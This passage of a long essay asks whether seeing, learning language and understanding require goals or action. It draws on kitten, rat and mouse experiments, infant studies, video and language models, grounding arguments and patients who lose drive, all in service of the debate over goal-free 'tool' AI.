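Some of the choices are entirely internal, such as A*'s choice of which junction to examine next. A person could hardly approve each of these choices, but making them doesn't give a route planner preferences about the outside world. The cognitive argument is therefore convincing as a claim that intelligent systems must direct their own computation, but less convincing as a claim that they must have preferences about the world. Choices about what to read or which program to run fall in between, because they can affect other people's computers as well as the system's own knowledge.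 Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds to a language model bear on this argument much more directly than sales of agents do.

### How far the parallel with minds goes

Like Fodor's model of the mind, Karnofsky's proposal has a stage that produces a report and a separate stage that acts on it, but the dividing line is in a different place. Fodor's modules identify a chair or parse a sentence without regard to what the person wants. Karnofsky's tool makes plans, which Fodor left to the central systems, and it can't start until someone gives it a purpose. In the terms of active inference, it still has a preference distribution, which the user supplies for each question. Karnofsky therefore separates planning from action. LawZero's design would go further by having the system only predict.

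Drexler uses the words "modularity" and "encapsulation", but he takes them from software engineering, where encapsulation means that other parts of a program can use a component without depending on how it works inside. His translator has a limited purpose, but it could draw on everything known about chemistry or history. Fodor limits the information a system can use, so his parser can't even draw on what the listener knows about the speaker.

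Gwern's cognitive argument is closer to the action-oriented view, on which perceivers find things out by moving their eyes and heads. The tester who chooses where to measure the cable explores in much the same way. But O'Regan and Noë hold that perceiving *consists in* a skill of this kind, so a creature without it would not see at all, while Gwern claims only that choosing makes a system better at learning. The person with random readings still finds the break eventually, and a language model may likewise compensate for not choosing its training text by learning from an enormous amount of it.

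## Whether learning to perceive requires action or reward

Choosing where to test a broken cable only saves time, but learning to see might require action. An animal that never moved itself around in the light might never learn to see properly, however long it looked. Richard Held and Alan Hein tested this idea on kittens in 1963, in what became the best-known experiment on the subject.

### The kitten carousel

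Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens, most of which had lived in the dark since birth. They put each pair in a lighted drum with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness at one end of a pivoting bar and could walk around. The other rode in a small gondola at the other end, with its feet off the floor. When the first kitten walked or turned, the bar moved the second in the same way, so the two saw much the same thing. Between sessions, both kittens could walk around, but only in the dark.

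Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens, like normal ones, would stretch out their paws before touching a table they were lowered toward and blink when an object came toward their face. They also put the kittens on a "visual cliff", a platform with a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other, both under glass. The kittens that had walked passed all three tests. Those that had ridden failed them, stepping off either side of the cliff about equally often. Held and Hein then let these passive kittens run about in a lighted room, and after two days the kittens stretched out their paws and avoided the deep side like the others.

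All of these tests required the kittens to move, so a kitten might see the drop and still step over the edge because it had never connected what it saw with what its own legs did. The passive kittens weren't blind, as their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects. Their recovery after two days in the light would make sense if they could already see depth and only had to learn to use it. But the active kittens had needed only around 30 hours on the carousel to start placing their paws correctly, so two days may have been long enough for the passive kittens to learn everything from scratch. The experiment shows that kittens need experience of moving themselves in order to guide their movements by sight, but it doesn't establish how much the passive kittens could see.

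### Causing, choosing and being rewarded

A learner can be active in at least three ways. It may *cause* its input, as when turning the head shifts the image on the eye. It may *choose* its input, by looking where it expects to learn something. And it may be *rewarded*, so that what it learns depends on how well its responses are rewarded. A motor that turns a camera at random causes the camera's input but doesn't choose it. A dog in an obedience class is rewarded with biscuits for responding to commands that it neither caused nor chose.

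Choosing and being rewarded involve goals, but causing changes in what one sees does not, because a motor could produce them. The kitten carousel, the most famous evidence that perception needs action, tests mainly the effect of causing such changes. The active kitten decided when to walk, but it had only stripes to look at and so little to choose between, and neither kitten was rewarded for looking.

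### Rats, mice and missing rewards

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik had rats run a maze once a day. One group found a food reward at the end every time, while another found none until day 11. On day 12, the second group did as well as the first, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the second group had been learning the layout all along but didn't use what they knew until they had a reason to, a pattern psychologists call latent learning.

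The latent learning experiment shows more clearly that rats can learn without food than that they can learn without reward. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found a persistent error, the claim that such experiments show *unequivocally* that learning needs no reinforcement. A rat may find it rewarding to explore, for example, or to get out of the maze at the end of the trial. The rats also chose where to go, so their own movements determined what they saw.

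Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, looked for the effect of reward inside the brain. Mice ran on a ball with their heads held still while screens around them showed one of two virtual corridors, whose walls had different textures, such as leaves and circles. Mice in the task group were thirsty and could get water in only one corridor. After about two weeks, they licked in that corridor in anticipation of the water. Mice in the other group ran through the same corridors for similar periods, but were not thirsty and got no water.

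The researchers recorded between about 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at a time and measured how well each one distinguished the corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁/2 + σ₂/2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average responses in the two corridors, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much those responses vary. If a neuron averages 12 in the leaf corridor and 10 in the circle corridor, with standard deviations of 4 and 6, its d′ is 2/5, or 0.4. Zhong and colleagues counted a neuron as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction.

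Selective neurons became much more common in the visual areas toward the middle of the brain, and the change was similar in both groups. It did not occur in mice that had run through corridors with plain gratings on the walls, so the particular textures caused it, not the running or the equipment. The main comparison included only four task mice and nine unrewarded mice, so it could have missed a modest effect of reward.

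A later stage is more surprising. The researchers introduced a second corridor, which never contained water, made from a different part of the same photograph of leaves. The task mice licked there at first and then learned not to. As they learned, their neurons, which had first responded to the new leaves much as they did to the old ones, began to respond to them differently. The same change occurred in the unrewarded mice, even though telling the two sets of leaves apart had never made any difference to what happened to them.

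Reward did affect neurons farther forward in the visual cortex. Some neurons there, in the task mice only, became active in the corridor with water several seconds before the first lick and fell silent when the water arrived. They were also more active on trials in which a mouse wrongly expected water among the new leaves. Neurons in the middle areas showed no such difference. The mouse brain thus seems to keep much of its record of what a place looks like separate from its estimate of how rewarding the place is, and only that estimate required training with water.

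Exposure without reward also helped mice learn a rewarded task later. In a separate experiment, 11 mice ran through the textured corridors for ten days without reward, seven ran through corridors with gratings, and five had no such experience. All of them then trained with water as the reward. On the first day they had to lick to get it, the mice that already knew the textures began to tell the corridors apart, and one of them stopped licking in the wrong corridor after about ten trials. The other two groups did not tell the corridors apart that day. By the fifth day all three groups did well, so the earlier exposure sped up learning but was not necessary for it.

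These mice still moved. The corridor advanced at a fixed 60 centimetres per second whenever a mouse ran faster than 6, and stopped when it slowed down. Each mouse therefore caused its scenery to move, although it could not choose which corridor came next. The mice may well have found running rewarding too, because the researchers had taken the running wheels out of their cages during training in the hope that they would run for longer on the ball. The experiment removed only the reward for telling the corridors apart. The mice were also between two and eleven months old, and the brains of untrained mice already distinguished leaves from circles to some extent. Unlike the carousel experiment, which was about how sight begins, this one is therefore about how sight improves.

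In *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning*, mice learned to sort sounds into categories. Some also heard the sounds passively, without causing them or getting feedback, either before training or between sessions. Mice on either schedule learned faster than those that had only the training. The researchers then trained artificial neural networks on the same task, and the networks that best matched the mice used passive exposure to learn statistical patterns in the sounds.

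Learning without rewards can also produce visual responses like those of mice. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* compares several artificial networks with recordings from mice. The closest match was a self-supervised network, which learns from the images themselves, without labels or rewards. A network's accuracy at naming objects in photographs did not predict how closely it resembled the mouse cortex. A good match doesn't prove that mice learn in the same way.

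### People who cannot make the movements

When we watch someone wave, our brains prepare the same movement. According to one theory, we understand other people's actions through this internal imitation, or motor simulation. If so, people who have never been able to make a movement should have trouble recognising it. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, ran eight experiments with people born with absent or severely shortened arms. Despite some variation between individuals, the participants perceived, predicted and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as other people did.

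The same researchers later qualified this result in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023), which compared eight people born without arms with 27 controls. In one test, viewers watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar, and named the action after each clip. Each action had 14 clips, whose lengths rose in steps from a third of a second to more than two and a half seconds. An answer counted only if the viewer also got all the longer clips right. By that measure, the median viewer born without arms needed 4.3 steps, and the median control needed 4.7.

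In another test, the actor appeared only as 12 moving dots at his head and main joints. Controls recognised a median of 14 out of 20 arm actions, while viewers born without arms recognised 10. For leg actions, the controls scored 17 and the viewers born without arms scored 18. One of those viewers was also born without legs, and did worse than the controls on both arm and leg actions. When the same arm actions were shown as ordinary video, nearly everyone recognised nearly all of them, so the difficulty came from the dots. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that silently imitating a movement helps viewers keep it in mind while they identify it, much as repeating a telephone number helps people remember it.

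They acknowledge that people born without arms may have developed unusually good vision to compensate, though they know of no evidence for this. Even if it is true, those people learned to recognise the actions by watching. The participants also differed a good deal, which is a more serious limitation. One had working hands attached just below the shoulders and could make many hand movements but not arm movements. All of them had moved and pursued goals since infancy, so the results concern whether recognising an action requires the matching movement, not whether it requires movement in general.

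Evidence on other tasks is mixed. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, asked people whether pictures showed a left or a right hand. People born with one hand made more errors than both two-handed people and people who had lost a hand later. But people born without a hand have also never seen that hand from the owner's point of view, so their errors may come from missing visual experience rather than missing motor experience. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with paralysed faces recognise expressions efficiently. Even a few such cases show that this is possible, but they can't show how most people recognise expressions.

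Eye movements are a harder case, because people normally see by moving their eyes several times a second. Gilchrist, Brown and Findlay (1997), in *Saccades without eye movements*, describe a woman who could not move her eyes. Her visual perception was "surprisingly normal", and she read fast. According to Liversedge and Findlay (2000), the condition was congenital and she was a university student living a normal life. She compensated by moving her head in quick jumps with pauses between them, much as other people move their eyes.

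A person can learn to see without ever moving her eyes. But this woman moved her head while she learned, in the same jumpy pattern that eyes normally follow. This suggests that sampling a scene one piece at a time is useful. Defenders of the sensorimotor theory can cite her case as support, since she had a skill for exploring the world and exercised it with different muscles.

Later tests found that sudden events at the edge of her vision did not attract her attention in the usual way, though she could still shift it deliberately. That would fit the theory that attention is a planned but unexecuted eye movement. *Typical exogenous covert shift of attention* gives evidence against that theory from three people who had never been able to move their eyes in one direction, either horizontally or vertically. Sudden events in that direction still attracted their attention, including at places they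 could not bring to the centre of their gaze by turning their heads. But all three had moved in other ways, like the paralysed people Aizawa describes.

### Learning from video

Experiments on machines can go further, because developers can train a model that neither causes nor chooses what it sees and gets no reward. Meta's V-JEPA models learn from video clips in which an area of the picture is hidden for some stretch of time. An encoder turns the visible part into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a second network uses this to predict the representation of the hidden part. The model doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it needn't guess the exact position of each leaf on a tree in the wind. Training uses no captions, and the model's predictions don't affect which clip comes next.

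The best-known of these models, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports its results on two standard tests. V-JEPA 2 correctly identified the action in 77.3 percent of short clips of people handling objects. When it predicted what someone in a kitchen would do next, its top five predictions included the right answer about 40 percent of the time. To get such answers, researchers train a small additional program on labelled examples. That program learns from the labels which names go with which representations, but V-JEPA 2 learns the representations themselves from the video.

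*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), by Quentin Garrido and colleagues, borrows a method from research on babies, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. The researchers showed a V-JEPA model pairs of clips. In one clip of each pair, an object did something impossible, such as vanishing behind a screen. They measured the model's "surprise" as its prediction error, and took the clip with the larger error to be the impossible one. Across three sets of tests, the error was significantly larger for the impossible events. Garrido and colleagues conclude that an understanding of how objects behave need not be innate. Their result also counts against the idea that this understanding must come from handling objects, since the model had never handled any.

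The understanding is patchy. On IntPhys 2, a harder set of tests from 2025 with more complex simulated scenes, most models at the time scored close to chance. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that a popular way of training related models has a blind spot. If a model only has to predict the representation of a single next frame, its target contains no information about speed, because a still picture of a ball is the same whether the ball is rolling or at rest. The researchers confirmed the fault in models that other teams had released. (V-JEPA 2 itself predicts regions that extend over time, so the proof does not apply directly to its video training.)

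The researchers fixed the model's trouble with motion by giving it separate representations for where things are and how they are moving, and the new version was also better at planning. An enactivist might expect a system that has never moved to have this trouble, but the model had lacked a suitable thing to predict, and the researchers supplied one without giving it a body or a goal.

Other weaknesses lie in extracting what a model has learned. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) joins V-JEPA encoders to language models so that people can ask questions about a video. In earlier combinations, the language model made poor use of what the encoder had learned about motion, and making the models larger didn't help. With a different training method, the new models led every size class on eleven video tests, after 2 to 38 times less training on paired video and language than their rivals. Like the rats in the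 maze before day 11, the encoder had evidently learned more than the earlier tests could show. Several other successors appeared in 2026, including Causal-JEPA, which hides whole objects to push the model toward learning how one thing affects another (*Orca*, 2026).

Passive learning should be weakest at teaching cause and effect, and a robot has to predict what its own movements will do. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes how the developers taught a video-trained model to do this by training it further on 62 hours of recordings of robot arms at work, about one hour for every 16,000 hours of video used earlier. The resulting model could control robot arms to pick up and move objects in places that were not in its training data, without task-specific training or any reward.

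The passive kittens, too, needed only a short further period before they could guide their movements by sight. But they had to walk about for themselves, whereas V-JEPA 2 learned what movements do from recordings of other robots. It seems that a system can learn even the effects of action passively, and without wanting them, provided that its data include both the actions and their results. When V-JEPA 2 plans, people give it the subgoals, and it looks for movements that it predicts will achieve them. Like Karnofsky's tool, it gets its purpose from the user, and it had learned to interpret video before anyone supplied one.

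### Who held the camera

The videos themselves reflect people's purposes. People started filming when something was about to happen, kept the camera on it and put the result online. Developers then chose which videos to use. Even a camera strapped to a child's head, which researchers have used to teach a model words, turns toward whatever interests the child. V-JEPA 2 did not choose its input, but it may have learned faster because millions of people did. Similarly, the passive kitten's view of the stripes depended on where the other kitten chose to walk.

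People's choices about where to point a camera help a model learn from their videos, but they don't give the model goals. A photograph of a cliff contains information about depth whatever the photographer's reasons for taking it, and a model can extract that information without sharing those reasons. Experiments could measure how much these choices help. Developers could train one model on ordinary videos and another on the same number of hours from cameras pointed in random directions, then compare what the two learn. The second model's videos would presumably show a lot of sky and wall, and it might need far more footage to learn that objects still exist when hidden behind screens.

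## Whether learning and understanding language require communicative goals

Language is harder to separate from goals than vision is. A photograph shows how deep a cliff is regardless of what the photographer wanted, but people usually produce sentences because they want something from a hearer. The speaker's purpose may be part of what the words mean, and a learner may need communicative goals of its own to learn the language.

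### Meaning something by a yawn

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1957 that to mean something by an utterance, a speaker must intend it to affect a hearer, and intend this to happen because the hearer recognises that intention. Suppose a host yawns at midnight. If he is simply tired, his guests may realise that it is late, but he hasn't told them anything. If he fakes a yawn and hopes they will think it is real, he intends to affect them, but this works only if they don't recognise his intention. If he yawns enormously while looking from the clock to the guests, he wants them to see that he wants them to leave. This is the only one of the three cases in which he means, in Grice's sense, that they should leave.

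On Grice's account, a host who yawns to hint that his guests should leave must have an intention, but the guests only need to work out what it is. A guest can fully understand the yawn and still stay. The account therefore gives a good reason to deny that a system without intentions can mean anything by its words, but a much weaker reason to deny that it can understand other people's words.

Some psychologists think that children need communicative motives to learn language. Michael Tomasello and his collaborators argued in 1993 that a child can acquire words only if she understands other people as agents with intentions, because using a word is a way of directing someone's attention. Later experiments showed that great apes also understand others' basic goals, yet apes don't develop anything like human culture. In *Understanding and sharing intentions* (2005), Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues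 concluded that humans have an additional ability, shared intentionality, which lets them take part in activities with joint goals. It depends on a motive to share feelings, experiences and activities with other people. They argue that during the first 14 months of life this motive combines with the understanding of goals that humans share with apes, making linguistic symbols possible.

Apes differ from humans in many other ways that could matter for language, so the comparison can't show that apes lack language because they lack the motive to share. The theory is also more convincing about how language began than about who can learn it now. Creatures with no wish to share anything would be very unlikely to invent words, but they might still learn words that others had invented.

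### Live speakers and recordings

Between 6 and 12 months of age, babies become much worse at telling apart speech sounds that their own language doesn't distinguish. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested what it takes to reverse this decline. The researchers recruited 32 nine-month-olds from English-speaking American homes and randomly assigned half to hear Mandarin and half to hear more English. Over four weeks, each baby attended twelve 25-minute sessions in which an adult read children's books aloud and played with toys. Ten babies in the Mandarin group and eleven in the English group finished.

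The researchers then played each baby a repeating Mandarin syllable that sometimes changed to another syllable, and English speakers find the two syllables' consonants hard to tell apart. The babies had learned that a mechanical toy would start up after a change, so they turned their heads when they noticed the sound change. The Mandarin group scored 65.7 percent and the English group scored 56.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Five hours of Mandarin had made the American babies about as good at detecting the change as babies in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives.

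Another 32 babies got recordings of the same speakers, books and toys on DVD, half with pictures and sound and half with sound only. Among the 28 who finished, neither group did better than the babies who had heard only English. The DVD groups had heard more Mandarin than the live group, about 50,000 syllables against 33,000.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a live person attracts a baby's attention and motivates learning, and that babies follow the speaker's gaze to whatever the speaker is naming. On a five-point scale of attention, observers rated the live Mandarin group at 3.53, the video group at 2.79 and the sound-only group at 1.48. Attention can't fully explain the difference in learning, because the video group was much more attentive than the sound-only group but learned no more. But both groups were clearly less attentive than the live group, so the experiment doesn't separate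 the effect of a live person's presence from the effect of greater attention.

Young zebra finches normally have to interact with an adult to learn its song, but Kuhl and colleagues report that young birds also learn from recordings if they can play the song to themselves by pressing a key. These birds have some control over what they hear but nobody to communicate with, which suggests that active participation matters more than wanting to share anything.

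If babies need a social motive to learn language, it may be because they can ignore the speech they hear, for example on television. Training adjusts a language model to predict all the text it is given, so the model doesn't need a motive to pay attention.

### Finding words without a speaker

Babies do learn some things about speech from a loudspeaker. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, played 24 babies two minutes of synthetic speech in a flat voice with no pauses. It consisted of four invented words in random order, and ran "bidakupadotigolabubidaku" and so on. The only clue to where one word ended and the next began was how well each syllable predicted the following one:

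P(next syllable | this syllable) = frequency of the pair / frequency of this syllable

Inside a word this probability was 1, because "da" always followed "bi". At the end of a word it fell to about a third, because any of the three other words could follow.

The babies then controlled how long they listened to each test item by looking toward a light. On average they listened for 7.97 seconds to the words and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in a new order, which suggests that they found the new order less familiar. A harder version tested whether 24 other babies could distinguish words from strings made of the end of one word and the start of another. They listened to the words for 6.77 seconds and to the strings for 7.60. But the strings had also occurred less often than the words, so the babies might have been tracking only how often each one occurred. A follow-up, *Computation of Conditional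 Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, reports that babies do use how likely one syllable is to follow another.

Looking back on this work in *Statistical learning*, Aslin (2017) emphasises that the babies had no instruction, reinforcement or feedback. A machine produced the sounds, and nobody meant anything by them. Kuhl and colleagues think the babies in their own study faced a much harder task, because they had to pick up two consonants from tens of thousands of natural syllables spoken by several people. Social cues may become important only when there is that much to sort through. The babies who heard "bidaku" learned only that it was a unit, since it didn't refer to anything.

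### One child's camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a neural network could learn to link words to things. They used recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1 percent of the child's waking life and yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

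The network turns each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists more similar if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less similar if they didn't. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the penalty for matching a frame to its utterance as:

−ln [ exp(v·u / τ) / Σⱼ exp(v·uⱼ / τ) ]

Here v stands for the frame, u for the utterance that went with it and uⱼ for each utterance in the batch. The dot measures similarity, and τ is a constant, 0.07, that determines how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose a frame showing a ball has a similarity of 0.3 to "you want the ball" and 0.2 to the only other utterance. The network then gives the right utterance a probability of 0.81, and the penalty is 0.21. The formula has no term for the speaker's goal, and the network doesn't produce any utterances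 itself.

Vong and colleagues tested the network by giving it a word and four pictures to choose from. With frames from the child's own videos and 22 everyday concepts, it was right 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A network trained on the same frames and utterances in mismatched pairs scored 26.7 percent. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7 percent on these blurry domestic scenes. The original network was much worse at recognizing examples of objects from outside the child's videos. When the pictures showed 64 kinds of object on a plain white background, it scored 34.7 percent, while CLIP scored 99.4 percent.

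The network mistakenly associated the word "hand" with sand, because adults mostly talked about hands while the child was playing with sand. A child who followed the speaker's gaze to work out what they meant might well have avoided this mistake.

The network also had advantages over a child. It worked from written transcripts, in which someone had already separated the words, and it went through the same data repeatedly. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced this repetition in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*. Their model goes through the recordings once, in order, though it can revisit a store of earlier examples. It came substantially closer to the results of unrestricted training than other methods of this kind did.

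Vong and Lake repeated the original experiment with three children and a new test of 41 categories. The best networks scored 51, 49 and 43 percent. The lowest score came from the child whose parents often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't see. Such talk may be common. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, analysed 325 hours of speech recorded around 19 young children and found that only about 12.6 percent of adults' utterances closely matched what was in view. One that didn't was "when we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows". A learner that only pairs words with sights can learn nothing useful from that sentence and may be misled by it.

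As Vong and colleagues acknowledge, the child's actions and attention helped the network by determining where the camera pointed and probably what the adults talked about. Like V-JEPA 2, though, the network benefited from people's goals without having any of its own. It mostly learned names for visible things. Still pictures are a poor way to learn verbs, and pictures can't show the meaning of words like "although".

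### Command of a language and use of it

In 2024, the cognitive scientists Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and their colleagues proposed distinguishing *formal* competence, knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from *functional* competence, the ability to understand and use language in the world. For example, "the keys to the cabinet is missing" contains a formal mistake, while a grammatical recipe for a stew of poisonous mushrooms contains a functional one.

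A system without goals could have more than formal competence, because most of functional competence is knowledge or inference, such as knowing facts, following an argument or seeing what a speaker is hinting at. The recipe writer's mistake, for example, is a factual one about mushrooms. Using these abilities requires a purpose, but a user can supply one by asking a question.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

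In *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They illustrated this with a story, which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of their messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers both of them itself. The argument runs roughly as follows:

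- Meaning is a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate.
- The octopus has access only to the words.
- Nobody could reconstruct the intentions from the words alone.
- The octopus's use of language will therefore eventually diverge from that of someone who has such intentions.

Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus would eventually fail is the easiest part of their argument to test. They expected it to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that by 2023 language models were often giving plausible answers to questions like this. Models have improved greatly since then and now write programs, which is a stricter test because a program has to run, not just sound plausible. The prediction set no deadline, but anyone who expected text-trained systems to break down on practical questions was wrong.

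Bender and Koller could reply that today's leading models are no longer like the octopus, because developers also train them on images and on people's ratings of their answers. That is a fair objection, and it makes the newest models weaker evidence than older ones of what a model can learn from words alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments from 2022 in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick drew small grids out of text characters and gave language models a few examples of which position counted as "left" or "north". GPT-3, which had learned only from text, could then label positions in new grids, even when the researchers rotated the whole scheme of directions. It also did well at converting colour names into the numerical codes that screens use. Memory may account for some of the colour result, because the web is full of lists of colour codes, but it is a less likely explanation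 for the rotated grids.

The claim that nobody could reconstruct intentions from words is more plausible for the octopus than for a language model. The castaways both know what a coconut is, so they have no reason to explain it. A language model's training text includes encyclopaedias, repair manuals and trial transcripts, as well as millions of people telling each other "that's not what I meant" and then saying what they did mean. This evidence about intentions is indirect, but hearers never observe a speaker's intentions directly either.

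The remaining argument depends on how meaning is defined. If meaning is a relation to communicative intent, and only someone who has such intents can grasp it, then even an octopus that answered every question perfectly would understand nothing. No evaluation of a model could count against this version of the argument, but it is also much less interesting, because it no longer implies that the octopus would make any mistakes.

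### What a model's states are about

Coelho Mollo and Millière set communicative intent aside and ask whether anything inside a language model could be about coconuts, regardless of how human readers interpret its output. Researchers often say that a model's words need "grounding", and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of this term. One is sensorimotor grounding, such as linking the word "coconut" to a stored image of one. They argue that this only connects one representation to another and doesn't explain how the image came to be about coconuts. In their view, the kind that matters is *referential* grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing itself.

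On one proposal, a state must meet two conditions to represent something. It must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Evolution, learning or training must also have preserved the state *because* it carried that information, which gives the state a function it can fail to perform. Smoke has no such function and so cannot be mistaken, but a state whose function is to register coconuts is mistaken if it responds to a melon.

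Text can satisfy the informational condition because people who write about coconuts have usually encountered some, or have read people who did. For the other condition, a 2026 post by Coelho Mollo and Millière on *The Vector Grounding Problem* relies mainly on fine-tuning, the further training developers use to make chatbots helpful and accurate. Fine-tuning preserves internal states that track the facts because those states lead to true answers. More tentatively, the two argue that text prediction alone is sometimes enough. Networks trained only to predict moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the position on the board and affect which moves they predict.

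Neither condition requires the system to want anything. An image classifier's training preserves states because they track dogs and bicycles, and its developers set the standard of success. But fine-tuning is also one way a language model might acquire goals, so the tentative argument about prediction matters more for anyone who hopes to build a system with understanding and no goals.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved. In a comment on the post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes wouldn't change this. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that correlation isn't enough, which is why they require a history of selection. Another commenter replies that engineers also tune simple industrial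 controllers until the controllers' internal states guide them well, so controllers would seem to meet this requirement too. The theory does have this consequence, but it isn't disastrous, because Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a system can represent things without having a mind or understanding language. Their argument removes one obstacle to understanding but doesn't show that language models understand.

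### Understanding a goal without having it

Suppose a system with no intentions prints "The bridge is closed". The sentence has its usual meaning because English speakers have given it one, and the states that produced it may be about the bridge. A driver can rely on it, and it can be false. But on Grice's account, the system didn't mean anything by the sentence or tell the driver anything, because it didn't intend anyone to believe that the bridge was closed. Without intentions, it also couldn't lie or make a promise. Enactivists, who regard language as a joint activity, would add that the system isn't taking part in a conversation. None of this prevents the system from working out what the driver means.

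To do that, it has to represent the driver's goals. Tomasello and colleagues describe a child walking toward a closed box with a new pair of scissors. She may want the box to be open, or she may want to cut it open herself. If someone else opens it first, she will be pleased in the first case and upset in the second. An observer who predicts her reaction correctly has understood her goal but needn't care about the box.

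In the terms of Anscombe's example, someone observing another person's goals is like a detective who writes "he wants butter". The record is wrong if the man doesn't want butter, but the detective can write it without wanting any himself. A language model predicting the next line of a story constantly has to track what the characters want in this way, because what they say depends on it. Similarly, the great apes that Tomasello and colleagues describe understand what others are trying to do without much urge to join in, although they have plenty of goals of their own.

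A record of someone's goal contains most of what a system would need to pursue that goal. If the detective handed his notes to an assistant and said "get these", the same words would serve as a shopping list.

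## What brain disorders show about losing drive or losing language

A detective who describes a man's goals without sharing them still has many other goals. A few people with brain damage, however, seem to want almost nothing. If they can still see, understand speech and solve problems, those abilities can operate with very little motivation.

### Double dissociation

One such patient wouldn't prove much, because brain damage might weaken every ability at once and drive might just be the first to fail. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which one kind of damage impairs one function and spares another, while a different kind of damage does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook example of damage to Broca's area, which impairs speaking, and damage to Wernicke's area, which impairs understanding.

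*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that this pattern can't come from a single quantity p, such as the general health of the brain, if neither the language score C = f(p) nor the drive score D = g(p) ever falls as p rises. Suppose Anna scores 90 for language and 20 for drive, while Ben scores 30 and 80. Anna's better language score would require her p to be higher than Ben's, but her worse drive score would require it to be lower, so the two scores must depend on more than one quantity. The proof is about experimental conditions, and it applies to patients only if f and g are the same for everyone.

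A double dissociation needn't reveal two modules, even if it shows that more than one thing is involved. Critics object that psychologists who infer modules from a double dissociation have already assumed that the mind is modular. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that double dissociations can also arise in networks that spread their processing over shared parts. This is a serious problem for anyone defending encapsulation, but it matters less here, because an ability might work without goals even if it isn't a module.

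A bigger limitation is that adults who lose their drive learned to see and speak while they still had it, just as D.F. had reached for things all her life before she was poisoned. Their cases provide evidence about how a competence operates, but almost none about how anyone could acquire it.

### People who do nothing until asked

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. Small strokes then damaged both sides of his basal ganglia, groups of cells deep in the brain that help to turn motives into actions. He lost his appetite and his enthusiasm for everything, though he didn't seem sad or bored. In seven years he never started a conversation with the neurologist. He would sit opposite him, silent and motionless, until he heard a question, and then usually gave a brief and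 very appropriate answer. When asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always said that he had been thinking of nothing.

His memory, concentration and spatial skills were normal, and his general intellectual level was high. The only test he clearly failed was the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which people have to work out an unstated sorting rule from being told whether each attempt is right. He had not found the first rule after 50 attempts.

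The neurologist Dominique Laplane had described the same condition a few years earlier, in one patient after a wasp sting and in another after carbon monoxide poisoning. He attributed it to a loss of "auto-activation", and many neurologists now call it auto-activation deficit. Habib also retells the case of a 19-year-old woman whose parents left her on a bench in a Corsican village one morning to rest. They found her in the same place after sunset. Another time she was badly sunburnt on a beach because she didn't move as the shade of her umbrella shifted. The doctors who reported her case wrote that such patients perform any activity correctly if someone prompts them strongly enough.

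Akinetic mutism is the extreme form of this loss of drive. *On the pathophysiology and treatment of akinetic mutism* (Arnts, van Erp and colleagues, 2020) describes patients who are awake and whose eyes follow what goes on around them, but who hardly speak or move, don't start eating or drinking, and seem indifferent to pain. It describes their language and awareness as intact. The language of someone who doesn't talk is hard to test, so much of the evidence comes from brief interruptions in the mutism. In the "telephone effect", a ringing phone or some other unexpected event makes a patient suddenly speak and move, and the ability disappears when the event is over.

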